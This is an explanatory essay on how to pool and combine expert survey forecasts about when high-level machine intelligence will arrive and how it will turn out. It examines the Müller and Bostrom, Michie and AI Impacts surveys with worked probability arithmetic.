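# Combining expert surveys on when advanced AI will arrive and how it will turn out

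## What the surveys ask, and how answers are combined

In expert surveys on advanced AI, researchers or people with a record of good forecasting give numerical estimates of when machines will match or surpass people at most kinds of work, and of how likely the consequences are to be good or bad for humanity. Such surveys go back to at least 2009. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest. The research group AI Impacts ran it in October 2023 and received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

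A timing forecast is a person's probabilities that an AI milestone will be reached by given years, and an outcome forecast is the same person's probabilities of good, neutral and bad effects. A combined forecast joins the two, such as the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2050 and turns out badly.

People want combined forecasts because many decisions depend on both when advanced AI will arrive and how it will turn out. A funder choosing between safety research that will produce results in five years and research that will take thirty needs to know how much of the danger falls in the next five years. A government considering a costly rule needs much the same information. An outcome forecast alone does not provide it. For example, the estimate from Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, about a one-in-three chance of a bad outcome, has no date attached.

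Some organisers have asked respondents directly for a combined forecast of timing and outcomes. More often they ask about the two separately, and the answers have to be combined afterwards in two operations. Pooling turns many people's answers to one question into a single answer. Joining uses answers to different questions to derive an answer to another question that respondents weren't asked. Each operation has its own difficulties, and the result also depends on which is done first.

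### The timing question and the outcome question

The wording of the AI Impacts surveys is typical. Their timing question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines working without human help could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

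Grace and colleagues then asked the question in two ways, each to a random half of the sample. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Under the fixed-years wording, they give the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each respondent provides three points, each pairing a year with a probability.

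A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Plotting probability against year and drawing a rising line through these points gives a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that HLMI has arrived by each year. The curve can never fall, since whatever has happened by 2045 has also happened by 2060, and Grace and colleagues discarded answers that broke this rule. The rise between two years is the probability of arrival in that interval, so this respondent sees a 40% chance that HLMI arrives between 2030 and 2045.

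The analyst supplies everything between the three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that such a curve can pass exactly through two of the points but generally misses the third. A probability "by 2050" read off one person's fitted curve therefore reflects both that person's opinion and the shape of the gamma distribution.

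The outcome question asks respondents to assume that "HLMI will at some point exist" and say how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be in the long run. They divide 100% among five answers: extremely good (for example, people flourishing much more than before), good on the whole, roughly neutral, bad on the whole, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Anyone who quotes a chance of a "bad outcome" from this question has to say whether it covers the last two answers or only the last. The calculation for combining answers is the same in both cases, but the results can differ a good deal.

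Because respondents are supposing that HLMI will exist, their answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. Someone who gives HLMI only a 5% chance of ever existing can consistently put 60% on a bad outcome, since the 60% applies only if HLMI exists.

Conditional forecasts also help break a large question into smaller ones. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters, who were chosen for accurate forecasts in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. They used the interviews to develop 75 questions whose answers would considerably shift a person's view of AI risk, and measured how much a forecaster should learn from each answer about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

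### Pooling across people

Statisticians studied how to combine expert probabilities long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classified a range of solutions and included an extensive bibliography. *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) reviewed the methods for risk analysis, which relies on expert judgment because hard data are scarce. Forecasts of HLMI are an extreme case because there are no past arrivals to count.

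The simplest rule, the mean of probabilities or linear pool, adds up everyone's probability for the event and divides by the number of people. Median pooling puts the answers in order and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of answers. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. It then multiplies all n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the resulting odds o back into a probability, o/(1 + o).

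Adamczewski illustrates the difference between the mean and the geometric mean of odds with two people who give probabilities of 1% and 10%. Their mean is 5.5%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1/9, which multiply to 1/891. The square root of that is roughly 1/30, which converts back to a probability of about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%, although that person now considers the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%.

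The median of two answers is the same as their mean, so the three rules can all give different results only with a third answer, here 50%.

| Answers | Mean of probabilities | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 4.6% |

In the three-person rows, the highest answer dominates the mean. When the lowest answer falls from 1% to 0.1%, the median does not change, but the geometric mean of odds falls sharply. This sensitivity is useful if the person who answered 0.1% has good evidence, which a rule that ignores the difference would discard. If that person is merely overconfident, the geometric mean of odds carries the mistake into the group's estimate. A single answer of 0% makes the combined estimate zero regardless of the other answers, unless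 someone answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined.

Some evidence supports working with odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. The formula in effect takes the geometric mean of the odds, then moves the result further from 50% by an adjustable amount. It beat several widely used rules when the forecasts were checked against what happened. It is less clear how well this result applies to questions about HLMI, where nobody can yet measure whether the extreme answers come from the better-informed people.

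The main argument for the plain mean is consistency. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. The mean gives each event a third, so the total is 100%. The same constraint applies to outcome forecasts, since the shares for good, neutral and bad must add up to 100%.

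One reply to the essay proposes rescaling the pooled shares so that they add up to 100%. The essay's author objects that the pooled probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C. This would be awkward in a survey, because the pooled chance of extinction could change if the organisers split "good" into two answers.

The same essay describes a case in which the mean is exactly right. One expert has the correct, well-calibrated probability, the others add no further information, and nobody can tell which expert is which. Another reply gives the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1%, which makes a ticket look like an excellent investment. The mean goes wrong here because everyone already knows that the tenth person is mistaken, but people lack that kind of background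 knowledge about advanced AI.

No averaging rule correctly combines forecasts based on independent evidence. Suppose two experts both start from 50%, collect separate evidence, and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence worth 3 to 1 against the event. Together, their evidence is worth 9 to 1 against it, so the correct pooled probability is 10%, lower than either expert's own. If both had started from 10% and moved up to 25%, the correct pooled probability would be 50%. Surveys collect only the final probabilities, so an analyst cannot tell these cases apart.

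On balance, the mean seems safer for outcome shares, which must sum to 100%, while the case for pooling odds is stronger for single yes-or-no events. Neither argument is decisive for timing forecasts, because each forecast is a whole probability curve.

An analyst can pool experts' forecast curves by combining the probabilities at each year or the years at each probability. If one expert is certain that advanced AI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2070, averaging probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2030, which stays the same until it jumps to 100% in 2070. Averaging years gives certainty of arrival in 2050, a date that both experts rule out. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* shows that the two methods always give the same mean date and that averaging years always gives the narrower spread. It also finds that the narrower forecast can sometimes be the better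 one. With AI surveys, though, answers of "never" usually rule out averaging years. Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years in their 2023 data, and one such answer among a thousand adds 100,000 years to the average.

The median avoids the choice, because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. A person's curve has reached probability p by year t exactly when that person's year for p is t or earlier. So if half the curves have reached p by year t, half the years for p are t or earlier, and t is the median year. Adamczewski chose the median for this convenience, but had very low confidence that it was better than the mean.

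### Joining across questions

For any one person, probability theory fixes the way to join the two forecasts:

P(arrives by year t and goes badly) = P(arrives by t) × P(goes badly, given that it arrives by t)

Someone who gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 40% chance of going badly if it does, should put the chance that it arrives by 2040 and goes badly at 12%.

The second factor is the problem, because respondents answer the outcome question assuming only that HLMI exists at some point. Their answers therefore give P(goes badly, given that it ever arrives), which averages over early and late arrivals. Suppose the same person is sure that HLMI will come eventually, and puts the chance of a bad outcome at only 10% if it comes after 2040. Their answer to the outcome question is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. An analyst who multiplies the two published answers gets 30% × 19%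 = 5.7%, less than half of the 12% the person believes.

Readers cannot detect the error from the two answers alone. Someone who gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2040 and a 19% chance of a bad outcome overall might think that every bad outcome comes from late arrival, which makes the chance of both 0%, or that every bad outcome comes from early arrival, which makes it 19%. Multiplying the answers gives 5.7%, which assumes that the date makes no difference to the danger.

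The usual argument against the assumption is that early arrival leaves less time to work out how to make such systems safe. But AI researchers disagree about whether slower is better. When Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. This evidence is indirect, because the question was about pace rather than arrival dates, but it suggests that the correction would raise the combined figure for some respondents and lower it for others.

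The timing question creates a smaller mismatch. Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption, so their timing forecasts are conditional too. Without that instruction, someone who sees a serious chance of a war that halts research would give a lower probability of arrival by 2040. Any combined forecast that uses the answer depends on the same assumption.

### Why the order matters

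Even if the danger doesn't depend on the arrival date, so that the outcome answer can replace the missing factor, the order of pooling and joining can change the result. For example, suppose expert A gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2040 and a 40% chance of a bad outcome, while expert B gives 10% and 2%.

Averaging the forecasts first gives the group a 50% chance of arrival and a 21% chance of a bad outcome, which multiply to 10.5%. Multiplying each forecaster's two probabilities first gives 36% for A and 0.2% for B, which average to 18.1%.

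The gap is the covariance between the two sets of answers, because the mean of the products always equals the product of the means plus the covariance. A is 40 points above the mean on arrival and 19 points above it on danger, and B is the same distances below, so the covariance is 0.40 × 0.19, or 7.6 percentage points. If the outcome answers are swapped, so that A gives 90% and 2% while B gives 10% and 40%, pooling first still yields 10.5%, but the individual products become 1.8% and 4%, with a mean of 2.9%. The separate averages are the same whether the people who expect AI soon are the more worried ones or the less worried ones.

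When the data allow it, it is therefore better to multiply each respondent's own probabilities first and then pool the products. Each product is a probability that a respondent holds (or would hold, given the assumption about dates), so the pooling combines probabilities of the event of interest. This is possible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey because every participant received the outcome question, 1,714 answers to the HLMI timing question went into the analysis, and the anonymised responses are public. A reader who has only the published averages has to multiply those instead.

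The joining rule does hold for the pooled group, provided that the conditional probability is the right one. The mean of the two combined forecasts is 18.1% and the mean chance of arrival is 50%, so the group's chance of a bad outcome given arrival by 2040 is 18.1/50, or 36.2%. That is far above the 21% from averaging 40% and 2%. Expert A counts for nine times as much as B in the 36.2% because A gave arrival nine times the probability. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes, following Dalkey, that averaging and conditioning do not commute, so their order affects the answer, and lists this among the standard objections to the linear pool.

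A related objection in the same paper applies here. Linear pooling can make two events appear connected only because the forecasters disagree. Suppose A and B are both sure that HLMI will come eventually, and both think that its date has no bearing on the danger. The pooled forecast still gives a 36.2% chance of a bad outcome if HLMI comes by 2040 and 5.8% if it comes later, which makes early arrival look about six times as dangerous.

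The order doesn't matter if the experts agree on the chance of arrival. If A and B both said 50%, their products would be 20% and 1%, with a mean of 10.5%, the same as from pooling first. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) turns this into a formal condition and shows that linear pooling is the only rule that satisfies it along with the paper's other assumptions. Requiring that the order never matter is too strict, because under those assumptions the only rules that qualify adopt one fixed expert's belief and ignore everyone else's.

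The geometric mean of odds has the same problem. Pooling each question first gives a 50% chance of arrival and a 10.4% chance of a bad outcome given arrival, which multiply to 5.2%. Multiplying each respondent's two answers first gives 36% and 0.2%, which pool to 3.2%. With geometric pooling, the chance of a bad outcome given arrival is the same whether the analyst conditions before or after pooling, but only if the analyst pools all three possibilities together: AI arrives by 2040 and goes badly, it arrives by then and does not go badly, or it does not arrive by then. That chance is 10.4%, but the chance of arrival becomes 46%, compared with 50% from pooling the arrival question alone, and the combined forecast is 4.8%. The methods so far give combined forecasts from 3.2% to 18.1% for the same four answers.

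Multiplying medians creates a similar problem, which is easy to overlook because surveys so often publish a median for each question. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and a 50% chance of a bad outcome, a second gives 50% and 1%, and a third gives 90% and 20%. The median answers are 50% and 20%, and their product is 10%. The three people's own products are 5%, 0.5% and 18%, whose median is 5%. The second person has the median timing forecast but is the least worried about a bad outcome, while the third has the median outcome forecast but expects HLMI soonest. Multiplying the medians therefore combines one person's timing forecast with another person's outcome forecast. The two results agree when the same person is in the middle on both questions and on the product, but published medians do not show whether this is the case.

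Longer chains of conditional questions leave more room for such differences. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates multiplied survey answers along a chain of steps leading to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and got 1.6% using the geometric mean of odds. The mean of probabilities gives 9.7%. Bates argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty in a chain spans several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. If most plausible worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, the typical risk can be low while the average is high. Anyone weighing a precaution against the expected harm needs the average.

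## Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13

Between November 2012 and May 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked four groups of experts when machines would match people at most jobs, and how good or bad the consequences would be. Writers on AI have often repeated the summary of the 170 answers in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. According to that summary, AI will probably reach human ability by 2040–50, and has a 90% chance of doing so by 2075. The summary gives a 75% chance that superintelligence, meaning machines that far outperform people, will follow within 30 years, and a 31% chance that "this development" turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

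These figures come from three separate questions, and Müller and Bostrom never multiplied them into a combined forecast. A reader who wants the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2075 and goes badly has to multiply them, and several features of the published figures make the result less reliable than it looks.

### Earlier polls

Forty years earlier, Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years computers would take to show intelligence "at adult human level" and rated the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. Of those who answered the takeover question, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

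Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, had already used the questionnaire on a smaller group. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) draws on archival records to describe a meeting on Lake Como in June 1972, where Michie gave the participants two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. Presumably he wanted to see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

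Michie published the timing answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom turned the graph into a table of percentages: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62%. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, reports 63 respondents, so the "percentages" are probably head counts that miss one person because of an error in reading the graph. If so, 27% of the respondents expected human-level machines in 20 years, 31% in 50 years and 40% in more than 50. This fits reasonably well with the rough three-way split described in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

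Nobody can combine Michie's two results into one forecast, because respondents answered the takeover question in words rather than numbers. Michie also did not report whether the people who expected such machines soonest were the most worried.

The polls shortly before Müller and Bostrom's were small and mostly reached people with a special interest in the subject. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The median years for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass for a human) and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. For a 90% chance, they were 2075, 2075 and 2100.

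A different audience could give very different answers. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held 50 years after the workshop that launched the field, the organisers asked when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

The closest model for the 2012–13 questionnaire was a poll that Sandberg and Bostrom ran at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks". The 35 respondents gave median years of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. Respondents also divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and overall put the most weight on the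 two ends of the scale. Many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so the result did not reflect a split between optimists and pessimists.

Sandberg and Bostrom also found that people who gave a later year for a 10% chance tended to put more probability on a neutral outcome. The correlation was 0.8, and it remained significant after a correction for the many pairs they had tested. If the same is true of other experts, an analyst who multiplies a group's separate timing and outcome figures will miss this link. However, Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and the group self-selected, and only 35 people responded.

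### Who took part and what they were asked

Müller and Bostrom emailed invitations to about 550 people from four groups and sent up to two reminders. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Its members were mostly theorists, often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy. The AGI group came from two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, and most of its members did technical work aimed at general AI. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for published researchers. TOP100 consisted of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

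Some people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom wrote to them only once but counted their answer in each group, so the 170 answers may come from slightly fewer people.

The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined the term because existing ones, such as "artificial general intelligence", might have tied the survey to a particular camp. They later had doubts about the word "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. On either reading, this standard is lower than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, where HLMI has to beat human workers at every task.

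A warm-up question asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%, while 39.6% of respondents chose artificial neural networks. About 30 people (17.8%) said that no method would ever contribute. Yet on the next question, only seven people said that HLMI would never reach a 50% probability. More than 20 people therefore seem to have said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, then named a year by which it was as likely as not to exist. Some of them may have misread one of the questions.

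The three main questions were these:

- **Timing.** Assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption", by what year is there a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability "for such HLMI to exist"? Respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".
- **Superintelligence.** Assuming that HLMI will at some point exist, how likely is it that machines far better than any person at most professions will follow within 2 years, and within 30 years?
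- **Outcome.** On the same assumption, how good or bad would the overall effect on humanity be "in the long run"? Respondents divided 100% among much the same five answers that the AI Impacts surveys later used, except that the form glossed "extremely bad" as existential catastrophe.

### The results

Across all respondents, the median years for HLMI were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median probability of superintelligence was 10% within 2 years of HLMI and 75% within 30 years, while the means were 19% and 62%. On average, respondents gave a probability of 24% to an extremely good outcome, 28% to one that is on balance good, 17% to a neutral one, 13% to one that is on balance bad and 18% to an extremely bad one. The two bad outcomes add up to the 31% in the summary.

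| Group | Answers / invited | Median year, 50% chance | Median year, 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years (median) | Bad or extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 / 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 / 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 / 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 / 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 / 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

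The groups differ more on outcomes than on dates. The most-cited researchers and the Greek association put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in five, while the two conference groups, PT-AI and AGI, put it at more than one in three. For an extremely bad outcome alone, the most-cited researchers gave 8% and the Greek association 6%, compared with 18% for PT-AI and 24% for AGI.

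The survey's results page on PT-AI, the website of the conference series, has different outcome shares: 26%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 19%. They add up to 110%, which is impossible if every respondent's answers added up to 100% and the averages covered everyone. Perhaps some people left options blank instead of entering 0%, and each average covered only the people who had filled in that option. Dividing all five shares by 1.1 gives the same 31% total for the two bad outcomes, so the discrepancy hardly matters for the combined forecast.

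### Multiplying the figures

To combine timing and outcome, take the 90% chance of HLMI by 2075 and multiply it by the 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome:

0.9 × 0.31 = 0.279, or about 28%

This is the chance that HLMI exists by 2075 and its long-run impact is bad. The harm could come long after 2075. The same calculation gives about 16% with 2040 as the cutoff and 3% with 2022.

The joining rule strictly needs the chance of a bad outcome if HLMI arrives by a given date, but respondents gave the chance if it ever arrives. The survey can still support a rough combined figure for 2075, but almost none for 2040. Suppose someone is sure that HLMI will come eventually, gives it a 90% chance of coming by 2075, and puts the chance of a bad outcome at 31%. At most 10 percentage points of that 31% can come from arrivals after 2075, so the combined figure must be between 21% and 31%. For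 2040, it could be anywhere from 0% to 31%, because half of the chance of arrival falls after that date and could account for the full 31%.

The timing of superintelligence takes a similar step. If HLMI exists by 2075, then 30 more years lead to 2105:

0.9 × 0.62 = 0.558, or about 56%, with the mean probability of superintelligence within 30 years

0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, or about 68%, with the median

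Both figures are probably too low as estimates of the chance of superintelligence by 2105. The calculation leaves out the possibilities that HLMI arrives in 2040 and takes more than 30 of the 65 years remaining to lead to superintelligence, or that it arrives in 2080 and still does so in time. It also assumes that the time from HLMI to superintelligence doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

Multiplying all three figures in the summary (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.31, or about 21%) does not give the probability of superintelligence followed by a bad outcome. The outcome question told respondents to assume only that HLMI would exist, so their 31% already averages over futures with and without superintelligence. Multiplying by 75% discounts for the same uncertainty twice. The mistake is easy to make because Müller and Bostrom reported the outcome answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence",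 and their summary puts the 31% straight after the sentence about superintelligence.

The chance of a bad outcome given superintelligence could be quite different from 31%. If every bad outcome required superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, that chance would be 0.31/0.62, or 50%. If HLMI were just as dangerous without superintelligence, for example because governments misused it, the chance would stay at 31%. Respondents did not say which case they had in mind.

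### Medians, means and "never"

The 28% also mixes two kinds of average, since the 90% comes from a median and the 31% from a mean. Each choice is reasonable, because a few very late answers can pull a mean year far into the future, and the medians of five outcome shares need not add up to 100%. But the mix matters, since using means throughout would change the year for a 90% chance from 2075 to 2183.

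To match the mean outcome share, the calculation needs the mean probability that respondents gave to HLMI by 2075. The survey collected years instead, so neither year is quite right. That mean is probably below 90%, because a respondent more confident than the median could exceed 90% by at most ten points, while a less confident one could fall short by much more.

The "never" answers push in the same direction. Two people ticked "never" for a 10% chance, seven for 50% and 28 (16.5% of the sample) for 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians and means. Ticking "never" for 90% means only that the person thought the probability of HLMI would never get that high, not that they thought HLMI impossible. Most of the 28 gave a year for 50%, so they thought HLMI at least as likely as not to arrive.

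Leaving them out makes the group look more confident than it was. If everyone else gave a year, there were 142 answers, and about 71 of those put the 90% date at 2075 or earlier. That is half of the 142 but only about 42% of all 170 people. Counting the 28 as later than any date would move the median to the year that 60% of the 142 answers fall on or before, which the published tables do not give. The 50% date would change much less, since only seven people are missing there.

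### How much the AGI group matters

The AGI group gave 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%, although it made up only a fifth of the people invited. It also gave the earliest dates and the highest share of bad outcomes. The overall median date for a 50% chance is 2040, the same as the AGI group's median, while the other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. This may be why the summary gives that date as a range, "2040–50".

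Weighting the four groups equally lowers the share for bad outcomes from 31% to (35 + 36 + 19 + 21)/4, or about 28%, and the share for extremely bad outcomes from 18% to 14%. The chance that HLMI exists by 2075 and turns out badly falls from 28% to about 25%. Among the most-cited researchers alone, the median year for a 90% chance of HLMI was 2070 and the share for bad outcomes was 21%, which gives a 19% chance that HLMI exists by 2070 and turns out badly.

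None of these weightings is obviously correct. Equal weights give the 26 Greek respondents as much influence as the 72 from the AGI conferences, though there is no particular reason they should have it. The most-cited authors are the best known as AI researchers, but a high citation count does not show skill at forecasting social consequences. Changing the weights moves the combined forecast by a few points, and trusting one group alone moves it by about ten.

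The pattern across the groups also suggests that answers about timing and outcome are correlated, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's smaller poll. The AGI group expected HLMI soonest and put 12% on a neutral outcome, compared with 19% to 23% in the other groups. To see whether this holds for individuals, an analyst would have to multiply each respondent's answers before averaging. Müller and Bostrom posted the anonymised answers online, so this can be done, but their paper does not include the calculation.

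### The people who did not answer

Of the 549 people invited, 379 did not reply. Müller and Bostrom worried that experts who found HLMI unlikely, or thought the idea confused, would be least willing to take part. For example, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". He let Müller and Bostrom quote his reply, in which he said that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's record of failure and that even composing the questions was "a waste of time".

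This objection is hard to meet by adding more answers. Dreyfus could have ticked "never" three times, but for the outcome question he would still have had to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among its effects. Someone who thinks that assumption is confused cannot sensibly do this. A combined forecast leaves such people out, and readers cannot tell this from the final number.

To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three replied. The one from PT-AI gave dates later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. The two from TOP100 gave dates earlier than their group's median and mean, with a 50% year about 25 years before the median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later,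 but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

The check has weaknesses beyond its small size. The 25 people who ignored a personal appeal may well include the firmest sceptics, and their views remain unknown. Müller and Bostrom also reported the comparison only for dates, so the check has no bearing on the 31%.

The invitation may also have affected who took part. The letter to the most-cited authors gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, in which the results would appear. Some recipients could reasonably have guessed what the organisers thought, even though the questions carefully avoided loaded terms. The blog Slate Star Codex later complained that the survey had oversampled experts at "weird futurist conferences". That description fits the AGI group, but it fits the 55 respondents in the other two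 technical groups less well.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, and they told readers to take the numbers with some grains of salt rather than as good predictions. They argued that the likely arrival of advanced AI within decades and a serious chance of harm were reason enough to study the risks. That conclusion needs much less precision than a combined forecast does, and it would still hold after any of the corrections above.

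### How Bostrom used the survey

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the survey in a few pages of its first chapter. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to those pages, says that Bostrom gave the three median years and the 10% and 75% medians for superintelligence, and showed the outcome answers in a chart. The chart used "renormalized median" responses, whereas the paper has means. Renormalized medians are the median shares for each of the five outcomes, rescaled to add up to 100%.

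The mean and median can differ considerably when a few respondents are very worried. Suppose five respondents put 0%, 0%, 5%, 15% and 70% on an extremely bad outcome. The mean is 18%, the same as in the survey, but the median is 5%. Multiplying outcome shares from the book's chart by 90% is therefore a different calculation from the one that gives 28%, although both start from the same answers.

The guide's table of past surveys lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 as the median years of the most-cited researchers, but those are the figures for all respondents. The most-cited researchers' medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070, so the table puts their even-odds date ten years earlier than they did.

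In a passage that a commenter quotes in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Bostrom wrote that the survey's medians put too little probability on late arrival. A 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him. If the chance of arrival by 2075 were 80%, for instance, the combined figure would fall from 28% to 25%.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes the conclusion he drew from the surveys, which contains no numbers. Bostrom wrote that human-level machine intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, but might come considerably sooner or much later. He added that superintelligence may follow fairly soon, and that the outcomes with a significant chance of occurring range from extremely good to as bad as human extinction. He inferred only that the topic was "worth a closer look". This combines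 the answers more carefully than the summary in Müller and Bostrom's paper, since it keeps the uncertainty about each step and doesn't suggest that 31% is the chance of a bad outcome from superintelligence.

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had a one-question poll sent to 193 fellows of the main American association for AI research. It used the book's definition of superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67% expected superintelligence eventually but more than 25 years away, or after 2041. This fits with Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the most-cited researchers gave a median year of 2050 for an even chance of HLMI and a median probability of 50% for superintelligence within the following 30 years.

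## The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts has asked similar questions of much larger groups of researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest round has 1,580 respondents. The full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the expected dates seem to have moved earlier again, as they did between 2022 and 2023.

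The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, is still the largest of the four, and Grace and colleagues have published its results in detail. The pooled forecast gives a 50% chance that HLMI will be feasible by 2047, and respondents on average put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 9%. Multiplying the two gives 4.5%. But a different random group forecast when machines could do all jobs, rather than all tasks, and their answers put the 50% date at 2116. With that timing forecast, the product for the middle of the century is below 2%.

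### The respondents and their questions

For the 2023 survey, the organisers listed everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they found email addresses for 20,066 people, or 92% of the list. They first wrote to two random groups of 1,003 people and offered payment to only one group. After comparing the response rates, they offered everyone $50. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

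The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2022 survey had 738, all of them NeurIPS or ICML authors. The 2023 survey added four venues, which seems to have changed the results little, because its respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

Each person received only a random selection of the questions, and often one of several wordings of the same question. For the timing questions, each person got either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities wording throughout. The analysis used 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

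The AI Impacts surveys assigned question versions to respondents at random, so a large difference between the answers to two versions must come from the questions rather than the people. This makes the surveys unusually good at showing how much a forecast depends on how the question is worded.

### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves year by year. For example, if three respondents' curves give 95%, 30% and 25% for 2047, the pooled curve gives 50% for that year. Both steps involve judgment, as Adamczewski points out, and the resulting dates depend on the choices made.

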